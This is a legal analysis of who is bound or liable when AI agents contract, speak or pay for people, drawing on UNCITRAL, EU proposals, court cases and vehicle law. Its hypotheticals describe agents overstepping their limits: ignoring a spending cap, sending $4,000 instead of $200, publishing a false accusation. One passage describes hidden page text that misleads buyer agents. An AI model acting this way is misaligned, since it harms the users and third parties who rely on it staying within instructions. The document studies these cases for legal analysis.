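The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, is more explicit. It is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) calls automated systems tools with no independent will or legal personality. The definition of an automated system includes non-deterministic systems, so the drafters clearly meant to cover AI.

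Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what is customary in the trade. The person does not have to know about each step the system takes.

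The provider of a shopping agent has considerable control over how the agent behaves, but the buyer put it to work and wants a shirt. Most courts would probably attribute the $45 order to the buyer. In the earlier example of the office clerk, Article 7 might attribute the order to the clerk, and the ordinary law of agency between humans, which the Model Law leaves in place, could then attribute it to the employer.

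Article 7 adds that an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat attribution, so the buyer can't avoid it by saying "I never thought it would spend $45". The user in the original shirt dispute, who had told the agent not to buy anything, has a slightly better argument because it doesn't depend on the outcome being unexpected. That user could say that they were using the system to search, and so were not using it "for that purpose" when it placed an order. The argument is still hard to win because the test is objective and the shop saw an ordinary purchase.

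The Model Law leaves liability to other law, so the buyer could still rely on contract rules about mistake and claim against the company that supplied the agent.

Article 8 of the Model Law goes further, but it is optional for countries. The drafters put it in square brackets because they felt that existing law could deal with unexpected actions and that a special rule might disturb that law, although they accepted that some countries might find one useful. Where Article 8 applies, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The rule covers surprising results from systems that work as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders.

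It would rarely help the $45 buyer. Whether the overspending was beyond reasonable expectation is debatable. According to UNCITRAL, drafters described unexpected actions as those that would have led the user, had they known in advance, to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. A buyer with a firm $30 ceiling might meet that description, but a shop could reply that anyone who uses these agents knows they sometimes make mistakes. The second condition is harder to meet, because a $45 order for a shirt that costs $45 gives the shop no reason to suspect anything. The shop would have reason to be suspicious of an order for 450 shirts to a private address.

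Article 8 therefore helps most when the other side can see the limit. If the agent's request to the shop had included the $30 ceiling, the shop should have noticed that the order exceeded it. Agents and shops mostly lack a shared way to communicate such limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the questions the law has to answer for every act of an agent, including whom the agent acts for and whether that person has authority for the act. It finds that current technical protocols cannot supply the answers as fast as agents work.

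The exception also leaves open who has to prove what. UNCITRAL did not intend Article 8 to create presumptions or shift the burden of proof, so a country that wants the presumption version of the claim would have to enact one. The parties can also agree to exclude the exception, and a marketplace's terms might do this in a clause that neither the user nor the agent considers.

### A wider exception for consumers

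Europe's proposals have moved towards protecting the user. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attributed an automated decision to the operator, the person who decides to use the system. In May 2025 the institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, published proposed rules for "digital assistants" that help consumers make contracts. It hopes that legislators will adopt them.

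The 2025 rules still treat the assistant as a tool, but Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to the summary in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). The summary describes this as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach. It mentions no requirement that the seller knew something was wrong, which is a large difference from UNCITRAL's Article 8. A consumer whose agent ignored a clear $30 limit would have a good argument that it had deviated from reasonable expectations, even if the shop couldn't see the limit. Article 6 also gives consumers a chance to stop such an order, since suppliers must build in a way to confirm or object to what the assistant proposes, or let consumers opt out entirely.

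The exception protects the consumer at the expense of a shop that may have done nothing wrong. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern at the institute's webinar. She also doubted that the rules had departed from agency theory. There is some overlap, since an assistant that goes beyond reasonable expectations resembles a human agent who exceeds their authority. But under agency law, the outcome would also depend on what the shop was entitled to believe. If Article 22 works as the summary describes, the consumer benefits from limits on the assistant's authority without being bound by the assistant's apparent authority. Webinar participants suggested that the assistant's supplier might be best placed to avoid the risk. A shop would have less reason to object to the exception if it could recover its loss from that supplier.

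Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that existing EU consumer law gives no specific guidance on how the consumer, the provider and the trader should share the risk when an agent breaks a spending limit. He counts the lack of clear rules on whether agent-made contracts are valid among the most urgent gaps, and urges the European Commission to address these gaps in its planned Digital Fairness Act.

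A European buyer of an ordinary shirt may not need to know whether the agent's contract is binding. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases of goods without giving a reason, so the buyer could return the $45 shirt. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or most passenger transport, so it wouldn't apply to Fowler's eggs or the $350 flight.

Another EU rule could release consumers even from purchases that their agents made exactly as instructed. When a consumer places an online order, the trader must make sure that they explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay, typically by pressing a clearly labelled button. If the trader fails to do this, the consumer is not bound. Busch says it remains unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for a person. Agents that connect directly to a shop's systems don't use a button. If only a human can acknowledge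 the duty to pay, a consumer might not be bound by an order that an agent places alone.

Businesses can settle this question between themselves in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft clauses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. The European Law Institute had not approved the clauses when they circulated them in May. The basic clause makes each business bear the legal effects of what its own system does, with optional exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". The parties can define that as an action outside the limits in their contract, an action neither could reasonably expect, or an action that deviates from the settings the user chose in line with the contract.

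The choice of test matters when the contract and the agent's settings differ. Suppose a café limits its agent to $500 an order, but its contract with a wholesaler allows orders of up to $1,000. If the agent orders $700 of coffee, the order is within the contract's limit but above the café's own. The wholesaler would prefer a test based on the contract, which it can read, while the café would prefer one based on its settings. Under one of the draft options, the café must also give prompt notice that it rejects the order to avoid being bound. If it says nothing, it stays bound, much as if it had ratified the order by silence.

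### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

Both the American statute and the UN model law fall back on the general law of mistake. The leading case on how courts apply that law when no human made the contract is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

On 19 April 2017, a trading firm called B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. No person decided to make these trades. A fault had stopped Quoine's own program from supplying prices, so few orders were left on the market. B2C2's program had too little data to calculate a price, so it used an emergency price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. Meanwhile, Quoine's system calculated that some customers who traded with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for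 them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A majority of four judges held Quoine liable for the reversal, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

Quoine's defence relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that this applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows about the mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall*, an online shop had accidentally listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. Customers who noticed the error ordered the printers in bulk, and the court held the contracts void. Quoine argued that its customers had likewise been mistaken about the price of ether, and that B2C2 must have known.

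The argument failed partly because the customers' mistake was to assume that the platform would not break down. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the majority considered this a mistake about the circumstances in which the contracts would come about, not about the price.

The court still had to decide what B2C2 knew. No human at the firm was thinking about these trades when they happened, and the program couldn't know anything. The majority looked to Boonen's knowledge, because such an algorithm is bound by the parameters its programmer sets and will generally do only what it was programmed to do (RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*). If the program's behaviour was settled when Boonen wrote it, his knowledge was the closest equivalent to what a human trader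 would have known at the moment of sale.

WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out the test's two parts: whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, but the Court of Appeal extended the period until the contract was made. Without that extension, the test would not cover a trader who wrote a program in good faith, later noticed that it was exploiting someone's error and let it carry on.

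The extension did not help Quoine. Boonen emailed the exchange the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", so he clearly suspected a problem by then. But Clifford Chance notes that the email was evidence only of what he knew after the trades.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have viewed the trades on learning about them, and that such a trader would have recognised an obvious error straight away.

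### Does the reasoning work for an AI agent?

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes a deterministic algorithm as one that produces the same output from the same input. Language models often don't, but the larger difficulty is that nobody wrote a rule telling the model to pay $45 for a shirt, which would be true even if it gave the same reply every time. The court could look to Boonen because he had chosen the emergency price himself, whereas nobody made a comparable choice about the shirt.

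It is also unclear who would take Boonen's place. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the buyer. The provider's staff wrote general instructions for shopping and know nothing about this order. The buyer wrote the instruction but has little idea how the model will carry it out. The buyer is probably the best candidate, since they are making the contract, but they know mainly the $30 limit, which the agent disregarded.

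The court's view of what counts as a mistake applies more easily here, and it weakens the buyer's case. The buyer wrongly assumed that the agent would obey the limit, much as Quoine's customers assumed that the platform would work. The price on the shop's page was correct, and the agent submitted an order at that price. A court that followed *Quoine* could well decide that the buyer was mistaken about how the software would behave, not about any term of the contract. Even if the court decided otherwise, the shop would have to have known of the mistake, and it had no reason to.

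The two-part test works better when the shop deliberately misleads the buyer's agent. Suppose a shop hides text in a product page that causes AI agents to order a $30 shirt at $300, a price no human customer would accept. A person at the shop set that price and designed the page, knowing that only a misled agent would take the offer and intending to profit from it. It doesn't matter that the buyer's agent is unpredictable, because the test is about what the party trying to enforce the contract knew. But if the shop had left its pricing to an AI agent that came up with the trick on its own, there might be no programmer who knew of the trick or intended to profit from it.

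Mance's approach would work better in that situation, because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the trade. A court could ask whether a reasonable shopkeeper, seeing a $300 order for a $30 shirt, would have realised something had gone wrong. But sellers would be less sure which completed sales they could rely on, and an exchange or shop that handles thousands of automated orders a day needs to know this.

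UNCITRAL's drafters also discussed how to establish what a party knows or intends when a machine acts for it. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the party started it running. The drafters left the matter to judges because contract law varies so much between countries.

### Two chatbots that promised too much

Companies also launch AI systems that deal with the public, and customers sometimes try to hold the companies to the software's statements. Two decisions, one from Canada and one from China, reached opposite results.

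Jake Moffatt, the claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), used the airline's website to look for a flight after his grandmother died. A chatbot on the site told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

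The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. It did not enforce a contract on the chatbot's terms, so the case does not prove that companies must keep their chatbots' promises, although it is often cited for that. As a small claims decision, it also does not bind other courts.

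The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in a case that became public in January 2026. A user asked a general-purpose AI service about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user pointed out the error, the chatbot still said it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It later said it had been wrong, and the user sued the company behind it for 9,999 yuan.

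The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot declare an intention to be bound, for itself or as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer of its own, and the user had no good reason to think that a randomly generated promise of compensation came from the company. The court also considered whether the company was at fault for the false information. It found that the company had taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy and warn users about errors, and that the user had not shown actual loss.

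Both decisions rejected the idea that a chatbot can be a legal person, so this doesn't explain the different results. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) offers a better explanation. The law firm compares chatbots to vending machines and parking meters, through which a company can also make contracts. Whether the company is bound depends on whether customers reasonably understand the chatbot to be its authorised means of dealing with them. A customer invited to sort out an order with a "Customer Smart Assistant" could well think so. Air Canada had likewise put its chatbot where customers went for information about fares. The Hangzhou company offered a tool for answering questions on any subject, and nothing suggested it had authorised the tool to bet on its own accuracy.

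McDermott's test starts from the tool model, but it is almost the same as the test for apparent authority, because both depend on what the company led the customer to believe. If courts also apply it to shopping agents, the buyer of the $45 shirt will usually have to pay, because the buyer gave the agent a working account and a card and the shop had no reason to doubt the order. The shop would have a much weaker claim if it knew it was dealing with an AI agent and received an order that no sensible customer would place.

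## Who counts as the operator when an agent harms someone else?

The shop that sold the $45 shirt chose to deal with whoever was using the account, but an agent can also harm a stranger who made no such choice. Suppose the owner of a small restaurant asks a general-purpose agent to answer the restaurant's online reviews. A customer complains about cold soup, and the agent publishes a reply falsely stating that she has a conviction for fraud. She loses a job offer because of it. Contract law can't help her, because she had no agreement with the owner or the agent's provider.

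Many laws on vehicles and aircraft define an operator, the person the law treats as running the machine, so that police, regulators and injured people know whom to approach. None of these laws applies to software that answers reviews, but some make a person the operator merely for starting the machine. That makes them a useful test of the idea that launching an agent should make someone responsible.

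### Operators who only started the machine

The closest match is section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, which covers vehicles that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. The operator is whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". California kept this wording when it amended the section in 2024, as shown in the text archived in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024).

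Under this definition, a car owner who stands on the pavement and sends an empty car to park itself is the operator. The operator of a driverless taxi is harder to identify. The passenger may press a button to begin the trip, but the company dispatches the car, maintains the software and decides where the car may go. Either could be said to cause the technology to engage. The restaurant case is ambiguous in the same way, since the owner typed the instruction and the provider's servers ran the model. If the agent checks for new reviews every morning, the owner may have started only the first run.

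The definition also applies only within the part of the code that regulates autonomous vehicles, and it does not specify who must compensate an injured pedestrian. That is mostly a matter for tort law, so a person could be the operator and still owe the pedestrian nothing.

American aviation law is broader. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, operating an aircraft includes "causing or authorizing" its operation, with or without a legal right to control it. The federal aviation regulations in the eCFR have a similar definition. Several people can therefore operate the same flight. If a charter company sends a hired pilot up in a plane that is overdue for inspection, both the company and the pilot have operated it. Under a similar rule for agents, the office clerk in the earlier example and the employer who connected the account would both be operators, because the clerk caused the agent to run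 and the employer authorised it.

This wide definition is a poor guide to who should pay, and aviation law doesn't use it alone. The regulations also require a pilot in command, who has final authority and responsibility for the safety of the flight. They define operational control as authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight. For injuries on the ground, a separate federal provision makes an owner or lessor liable only if the aircraft was in their actual possession or operational control. So someone who leases out a plane for a year may count as operating it, because they authorised its use, but owe nothing to a person whose house it hits.

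The restaurant's agent has no pilot in command. Its owner can start it and switch it off, which is something like operational control, but the provider has that kind of control too.

### Why lawmakers moved away from the person who pressed the button

Florida adopted a launch rule in 2012 and abandoned it in 2019. The original law treated the person who engaged the autonomous technology as the operator, even if that person was not in the vehicle. The law now deems the automated driving system itself to be the operator while it is engaged. A driving system can't pay a fine, so the main effect of the change is to relieve the passenger of responsibility, and other rules have to identify a company. A similar rule for agents wouldn't help the restaurant's customer identify a responsible person or company, because she already knew the agent had written the reply.

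Under a Texas statute from 2017, the operator is instead the owner of the driving system, but only for deciding whether the vehicle has complied with traffic laws. The owner of a taxi fleet is usually a company that can change how the vehicles drive. Applied to AI agents, the rule would often favour the people who launch them, because most use software that the provider owns and runs on its own servers. Someone who installs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer would look much more like an owner.

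The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the vehicle most explicitly. Someone who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives. This immunity does not cover matters such as insurance, and it ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user fails to do so in the time allowed. The government will authorise a car as self-driving only if a company answers to regulators for how it drives. A licensed operator must oversee any journey without a user-in-charge. The Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

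The British approach came from a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. A central concern was that people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works. Blaming them for missing a rare failure punishes them for something most people would do. The person who switched on the system also can't correct its software, whereas the company can correct it in every car at once.

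California has moved in the same direction without changing its definition of an operator. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law have been able to issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond and may contest the notice. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as citing companies for moving violations by their vehicles.

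Manufacturers also need a permit. To get one, they must prove that they could pay a court judgment, and they must submit a safety case, which gives evidence that the vehicle is safe and covers at least 14 areas. The department can limit a fleet's size, speed and locations. The code still defines the operator as the person who engages the technology, but the state imposes these requirements on companies because no passenger could meet them.

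The comparison with cars has limits, which weigh against releasing delegators from all responsibility. A taxi passenger chooses the destination but not how the car drives, whereas the restaurant owner could have told the agent to be polite or to hit back at anyone who complained. Car makers also know that their product will drive on roads, and the regulator approves it for particular conditions. The provider of a general-purpose agent may not know that anyone is using it to answer reviews until something goes wrong.

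### A driver who was mostly to blame, and a manufacturer that had to pay

A more useful comparison may be a car that does much of the driving but leaves a person in charge. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver of such a car admitted fault, and a jury still ordered Tesla to pay damages.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steered the car and managed its speed, but it was a driver-assistance system, so McGee still had to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62.

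He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn him or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee accepted that reacting to a stop sign had been his job, not the car's, but he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The evidence about Tesla concerned much earlier decisions. Tesla said in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet its software let drivers use Autopilot on this road. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but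 did not significantly restrict his access.

McGee settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let those about the car's design and warnings proceed. She reasoned that McGee's admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

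In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owed him $23.1 million. It owed Benavides's estate another $19.5 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

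Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, and that such verdicts would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. Some evidence supports Tesla. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee's phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot. He was also better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But only Tesla could decide where Autopilot would switch on and what would happen to a driver who kept ignoring its warnings.

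Bloom refused the request in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and a coalition of business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Even if liability stands, the damages could fall. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to roughly $127 million.

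It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because an injured driver's own carelessness counts against the driver's claim. Marquette University Law School notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. Someone harmed by their own agent could face the same obstacle if they failed to supervise it, but the restaurant's customer would not, since she did nothing wrong.

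*Benavides* also suggests that a provider can't rely on its terms of service to shift every claim onto the user. OpenAI's terms require users to supervise their Dots appropriately, but a stranger harmed by a Dot has not accepted those terms. A provider's position would be particularly weak if its records showed that a user approved everything within a second and its software let the user continue. But the case is only one jury's verdict about a physical injury, and the appeal court may still reverse it.

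### Giving the keys to the wrong person

Negligent entrustment comes closer to the proposal about delegation, because the fault lies in handing something over. Under this American doctrine, a supplier is liable for the resulting physical harm if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use the thing dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Lending it to a sober friend who drives well is not careless, even if the friend later causes a crash.

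Florida goes further for cars. Its courts treat them as dangerous instrumentalities, so an owner is generally liable for the negligence of anyone they allow to drive, even if they chose the driver carefully. This is about as close as ordinary tort law comes to the strict version of the claim. The courts based the rule on the danger cars pose to the public, and that reasoning is hard to extend to every agent that can reply to a review or rename a file.

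In the restaurant case, the owner gave the agent an account with the power to publish in the restaurant's name. Negligent entrustment doesn't fit this neatly, because it assumes that the recipient is a person and that the harm is physical. Two related forms of negligence are more promising. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that people who delegate to AI agents could be liable for negligent selection, if they took too little care in choosing the agent, or for negligent supervision, if they failed to monitor it reasonably.

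The owner's liability would then depend on what they knew and did. An owner who read the agent's drafts for a month and found nothing wrong before letting it publish alone has a good defence, but one who had already seen it invent an accusation against another customer and left it running has almost none. Most owners would fall between these cases. They can't inspect the model, and Gabison and Xian accept that users may be badly placed to judge whether an agent has a defect. But it is common knowledge that language models sometimes make things up, and reading a reply before it goes out takes a few seconds. A court could reasonably find it careless to let an agent make factual claims about named people without anyone checking them.

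A court applying American defamation law would face similar questions. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states cannot impose liability for defaming a private person without some fault, at least where the statement concerns a public matter. The Constitution would therefore limit the strict version in some defamation cases, and an owner who had taken every reasonable precaution might owe nothing for a false and damaging statement.

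A provider can also be careless in giving a product to a particular user. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* did not sue Tesla for negligent entrustment, but the evidence about McGee's strikeouts would support such a claim, since Tesla had a record of his misuse and left Autopilot available to him. The provider of an agent would be in a similar position if it did nothing after learning that a customer had repeatedly used the agent to harass people.

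### If the agent were an employee

An employer can be liable without having been careless. If one of the restaurant's waiters had answered the reviews and falsely accused the customer of fraud, the restaurant would normally have to pay damages, because answering reviews was part of the waiter's job. The main limit on this rule, which lawyers call *respondeat superior*, is that the employee must have acted within the scope of employment.

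This scope is wider than what the employer permits. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and caused a crash, and the company was liable because he had been doing his job, though in a forbidden way. So a restaurant that tells its waiter never to accuse customers may still be liable if the waiter accuses one. Under the scope version of the claim, an agent that broke the same instruction would be overreaching, and its owner would not be responsible. Employer liability is therefore harsher on the delegator than the scope version, but milder than the strict version, which has no exception for conduct unconnected with the job.

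An employer isn't liable for what courts call a frolic, in which the employee abandons the job for their own purposes. A minor deviation, or detour, doesn't release the employer. A waiter who used the restaurant's account to attack a former partner would probably be on a frolic.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) adapts this distinction to agents. The court would examine the agent's log to see whether a chain of steps connects the user's goal to the harmful act. If not, the agent has substituted a goal of its own, so the user's liability ends and the developer is liable for a defective design. The court would not have to determine what the software wanted. The false accusation would probably not count as a frolic, because it was a terrible way to carry out the owner's request to reply to a complaint.

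However, Yao would not automatically hold the owner liable. For harm connected to the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies the result and leaves the method to the contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao would usually hold liable the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without adequate limits. For the blog post about Scott Shambaugh, Yao would judge the delegator by how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored signs of trouble.

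Gabison and Xian assume the opposite, that the person delegating has enough control to be liable as an employer would be. The restaurant owner can rewrite the agent's instructions at any moment, insist on seeing drafts or stop it partway through a message. Few employers have that much control over a waiter. Courts also consider the right to control someone's work, even if the boss never used it, which makes the owner look more like an employer than a client. Yao's comparison works only if the law makes a company liable in the contractor's place, because a contractor usually has a business that the victim can sue and the agent has nothing.

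The contractor comparison could also reward inattention. An owner who checks the agent's work every day and corrects its tone is exercising control, so he starts to look like an employer. An owner who types "deal with the reviews" and never looks again can more plausibly claim to be only a client. Liability for negligent supervision would partly correct this, but the customer would have to prove that the owner was careless, which she would not have to do if the owner were liable as an employer.

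Treating the agent as an employee raises a more basic difficulty. An employer's liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong. A waiter who publishes an accusation without checking it has been careless, but software has no duty of care to breach. To hold the owner liable in the same way, a court would have to ask whether a human employee who wrote the same reply would have been at fault. That may well be sensible, but it would extend the existing doctrine.

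### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties specifically for deployers, which it defines as people or organisations that use an AI system under their authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The restaurant owner is a deployer, but someone who launches the same agent at home to argue with a neighbour on a local forum has no deployer duties, even if the agent publishes the same lie.

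The owner doesn't have many duties either. The Act's main requirements for deployers, in Article 26, apply only to high-risk systems, and answering restaurant reviews is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Some deployers must disclose that AI wrote a text, but only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which a reply to a review probably isn't.

The owner's duties change if they ask the same agent to choose between applicants for a kitchen job, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.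 These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

The owner might also acquire the duties of a provider. Under Article 25, this happens to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. If a company sells an agent for everyday office work and excludes recruitment in its instructions, it could argue that an owner who used the agent for recruitment had made such a change. The owner would then have far heavier obligations than when launching the agent for the reviews, but might not notice any difference between typing the two requests.

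The AI Act doesn't give the customer a right to compensation from the owner. Regulators enforce these duties, and a victim must rely mainly on national law, where a deployer's failure to supervise a system might be evidence of carelessness.

### Frontend and backend operators

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation that would have made two kinds of operator liable to compensate people harmed by AI. A frontend operator benefits from a system's operation and has some control over its risk. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. The restaurant owner would almost certainly be the frontend operator, and the agent's provider would be the backend operator. If both were liable, the customer could have claimed the full amount from either, and the two operators would have divided it according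 to how much control each had.

Control in this proposal meant any action that influences how the system operates and so how far it exposes other people to risk. Launching the agent, choosing its settings, connecting an account or leaving it running would all count. The owner therefore couldn't avoid being an operator by showing that a scheduled task had started the agent. The definition did not require a business purpose, so it could also have included someone who used an agent at home.

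Operators of systems on a list of high-risk technologies would have been liable regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure, and would have needed insurance. For everything else, including most uses of a general-purpose agent, the Parliament proposed a rule very close to the presumption version. The operator would have been liable unless they could prove that the harm was not their fault, and they could not have escaped liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

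One way to prove this was to show due diligence, which meant having chosen an agent suitable for answering reviews, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. An owner who could produce the test drafts and a record of regular checks might have escaped liability. If the owner had launched the agent and forgotten about it, they would have had to pay, and the customer would not have needed to find out how the agent worked or what the owner had known.

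The proposal covered damage to reputation only if the damage was significant and led to a verifiable economic loss. The customer could have pointed to the job offer she lost, but someone who suffered only embarrassment would have had no claim. In 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower directive, which would mainly have helped victims obtain evidence and prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The customer's claim against the restaurant owner would therefore still depend on the law of the country where she brought it.

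## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions with someone's money?

In the United States, a person whose agent sends too much money out of their bank account can ask the bank for a refund, which is quicker than suing, but the refund rules offer little help if the agent disobeyed an instruction. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, require a bank to refund most or all of an "unauthorized" transfer. The regulation covers debit card payments and online transfers from personal accounts, but it usually treats a transfer as authorised even if the customer's agent disobeyed an instruction in making it.

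### A helper who goes too far

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. An agent told to send $200 has no actual authority to send $4,000, so on this test alone the consumer would have a good claim.

The definition then excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given an "access device", which means a card, a code or any other way into the account. A username and password would normally qualify. The exclusion lasts until the consumer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. Under the official comments on the regulation, if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given, a consumer who has not already notified the bank is "fully liable for the transfers".

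This is close to the strict version of the claim. The bank doesn't have to ask what the consumer told the helper, so the kind of written instruction that made Jason Lemkin's complaint against Replit so strong would make no difference. Unlike the strict version, Regulation E lets the consumer end their responsibility for future transfers by revoking the helper's authority, but the revocation has to reach the bank. Someone who presses "disconnect" in an agent's settings has told only the provider, and if the agent still has the password, the bank has no reason to refuse it.

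A sensible reason for the rule is that the bank sees a valid login and knows nothing about the instruction, while the consumer chose the helper and can ask a brother or a colleague to repay the money. The repayment argument is weaker for AI agents, which have no money of their own.

### A $200 errand that cost $4,000

Suppose a homeowner wants to pay a roofer a $200 deposit. On Monday 2 November 2026, she gives an AI agent her bank login and asks it to make the payment. On Tuesday the agent sends $4,000, the price of the whole job. On Wednesday she notices and phones the bank to say that the agent may no longer make transfers. On Thursday the agent transfers another $1,000 out of the account, and the roofer stops answering his phone.

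The homeowner bears the whole $4,000, although she approved only $200 of it. The bank bears the $1,000, because the agent's authority had ended before that payment was made. If the roofer had come back and done $1,000 of extra work, the bank could argue that the homeowner had benefited from the payment and that it was not unauthorised.

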